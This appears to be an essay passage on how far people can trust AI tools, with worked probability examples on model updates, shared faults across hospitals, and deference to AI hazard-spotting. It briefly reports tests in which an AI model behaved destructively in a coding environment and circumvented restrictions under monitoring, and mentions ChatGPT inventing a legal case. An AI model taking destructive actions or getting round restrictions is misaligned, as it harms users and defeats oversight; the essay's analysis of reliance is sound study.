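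Without the update, the same mistake would have lowered it only to 87%. An error soon after an update is a much stronger warning than the same error from a program that has not changed.

After an ordinary doubt, about six right answers in a row would bring her back to 99%. But as shown earlier, she needs about 3,000 uses without a severe failure to be reasonably confident that the rate of such failures is below 1 in 1,000. If she uses the program 30 times a day and a new version arrives every 60 days, she gets at most 1,800 uses of each version. Her own experience then can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 600, unless she has reason to think that the versions fail in similar ways.

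AI models can change a great deal between versions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in a coding environment. When researchers supplied the beginning of the model's response, it behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so these are not rates for normal use. But someone who had learned how far to trust the older model would have had to learn how far to trust the new one.

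According to the same summary, Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At exactly 0.01%, a person whose agent produced 100 responses a day would have a 74% chance of going a month without a case. A new version could make such cases ten times more common or ten times rarer, and many users would notice no difference.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance* encourages developers to tell users when they have changed a model in response to feedback, so that users can adjust their expectations. But news of an improvement tends to raise trust in an algorithm, even if the algorithm still makes its worst error. A pharmacist would learn more from an announcement that listed the severe failures the supplier had tested for and how often each still occurred.

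### When everyone uses the same model

When a pharmacist misreads a dosing table, the error usually affects only her own patients, but a fault in a program used by 1,000 hospitals may cause all of them to give the same wrong dose on the same day.

Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals asks for one dose a day and gets a wrong one on average once in 1,000 days. If the errors are independent, the hospitals will average one wrong dose a day between them, and will get more than five on only about one day in 1,700. If the errors come from a shared fault, nothing goes wrong on about 999 days out of 1,000, and on the other day every hospital gets a wrong dose. The average is the same in both cases, so a supplier that reports only the error rate conceals the difference.

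Shared faults also make a clean record less informative. Hospitals that pool their experience over 100 days have a record of 100,000 uses. If none of those uses failed and errors were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 100,000. But if a fault affects every hospital on the same day, they have observed only 100 separate days, and can't rule out that it will occur on 3 days in every 100.

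*Measuring and mitigating overreliance* raises this concern about hospitals, infrastructure and public safety, where many organisations may buy the same system. It also warns that financial markets could crash if several AI systems misread the same news in a similar way. These scenarios are hypothetical. If such a failure occurred, many people would see it at once, so we should expect a sharp drop in reliance rather than the slow drift that follows scattered failures.

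A shared fault can also spread to the tools people use for checking. The New York judge attached one of ChatGPT's invented cases to the 2023 decision as an example. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, took in the fake case's full text and added links to its citations, which led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days, but until then a lawyer who searched for the case could have found it in the databases lawyers use to check that a case is real.

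Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes the case for using imperfect AI despite such risks. If a laboratory researcher spots 80% of hazards, an AI system spots 70%, and their misses are independent, both will miss only

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

or 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. Radpour argues that a system of this kind is valuable because it does not get tired or stop noticing familiar dangers. The most dangerous situation, on this view, is one in which people defer to the AI, so that its errors become theirs.

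We can extend the example to see how much deference would cancel the benefit. Suppose the researcher acts on every hazard the AI points out, but stops looking in a share d of the cases where it points out nothing. The share of hazards that both miss is then

0.30 × (d + (1 − d) × 0.20) = 0.06 + 0.24d

This exceeds 20% once d is above about 58%, so a researcher who relies on the AI's silence more often than that would be safer without the AI.

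Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, so at least some clinicians benefit from imperfect advice. However, those percentages don't distinguish fatal errors from minor ones.
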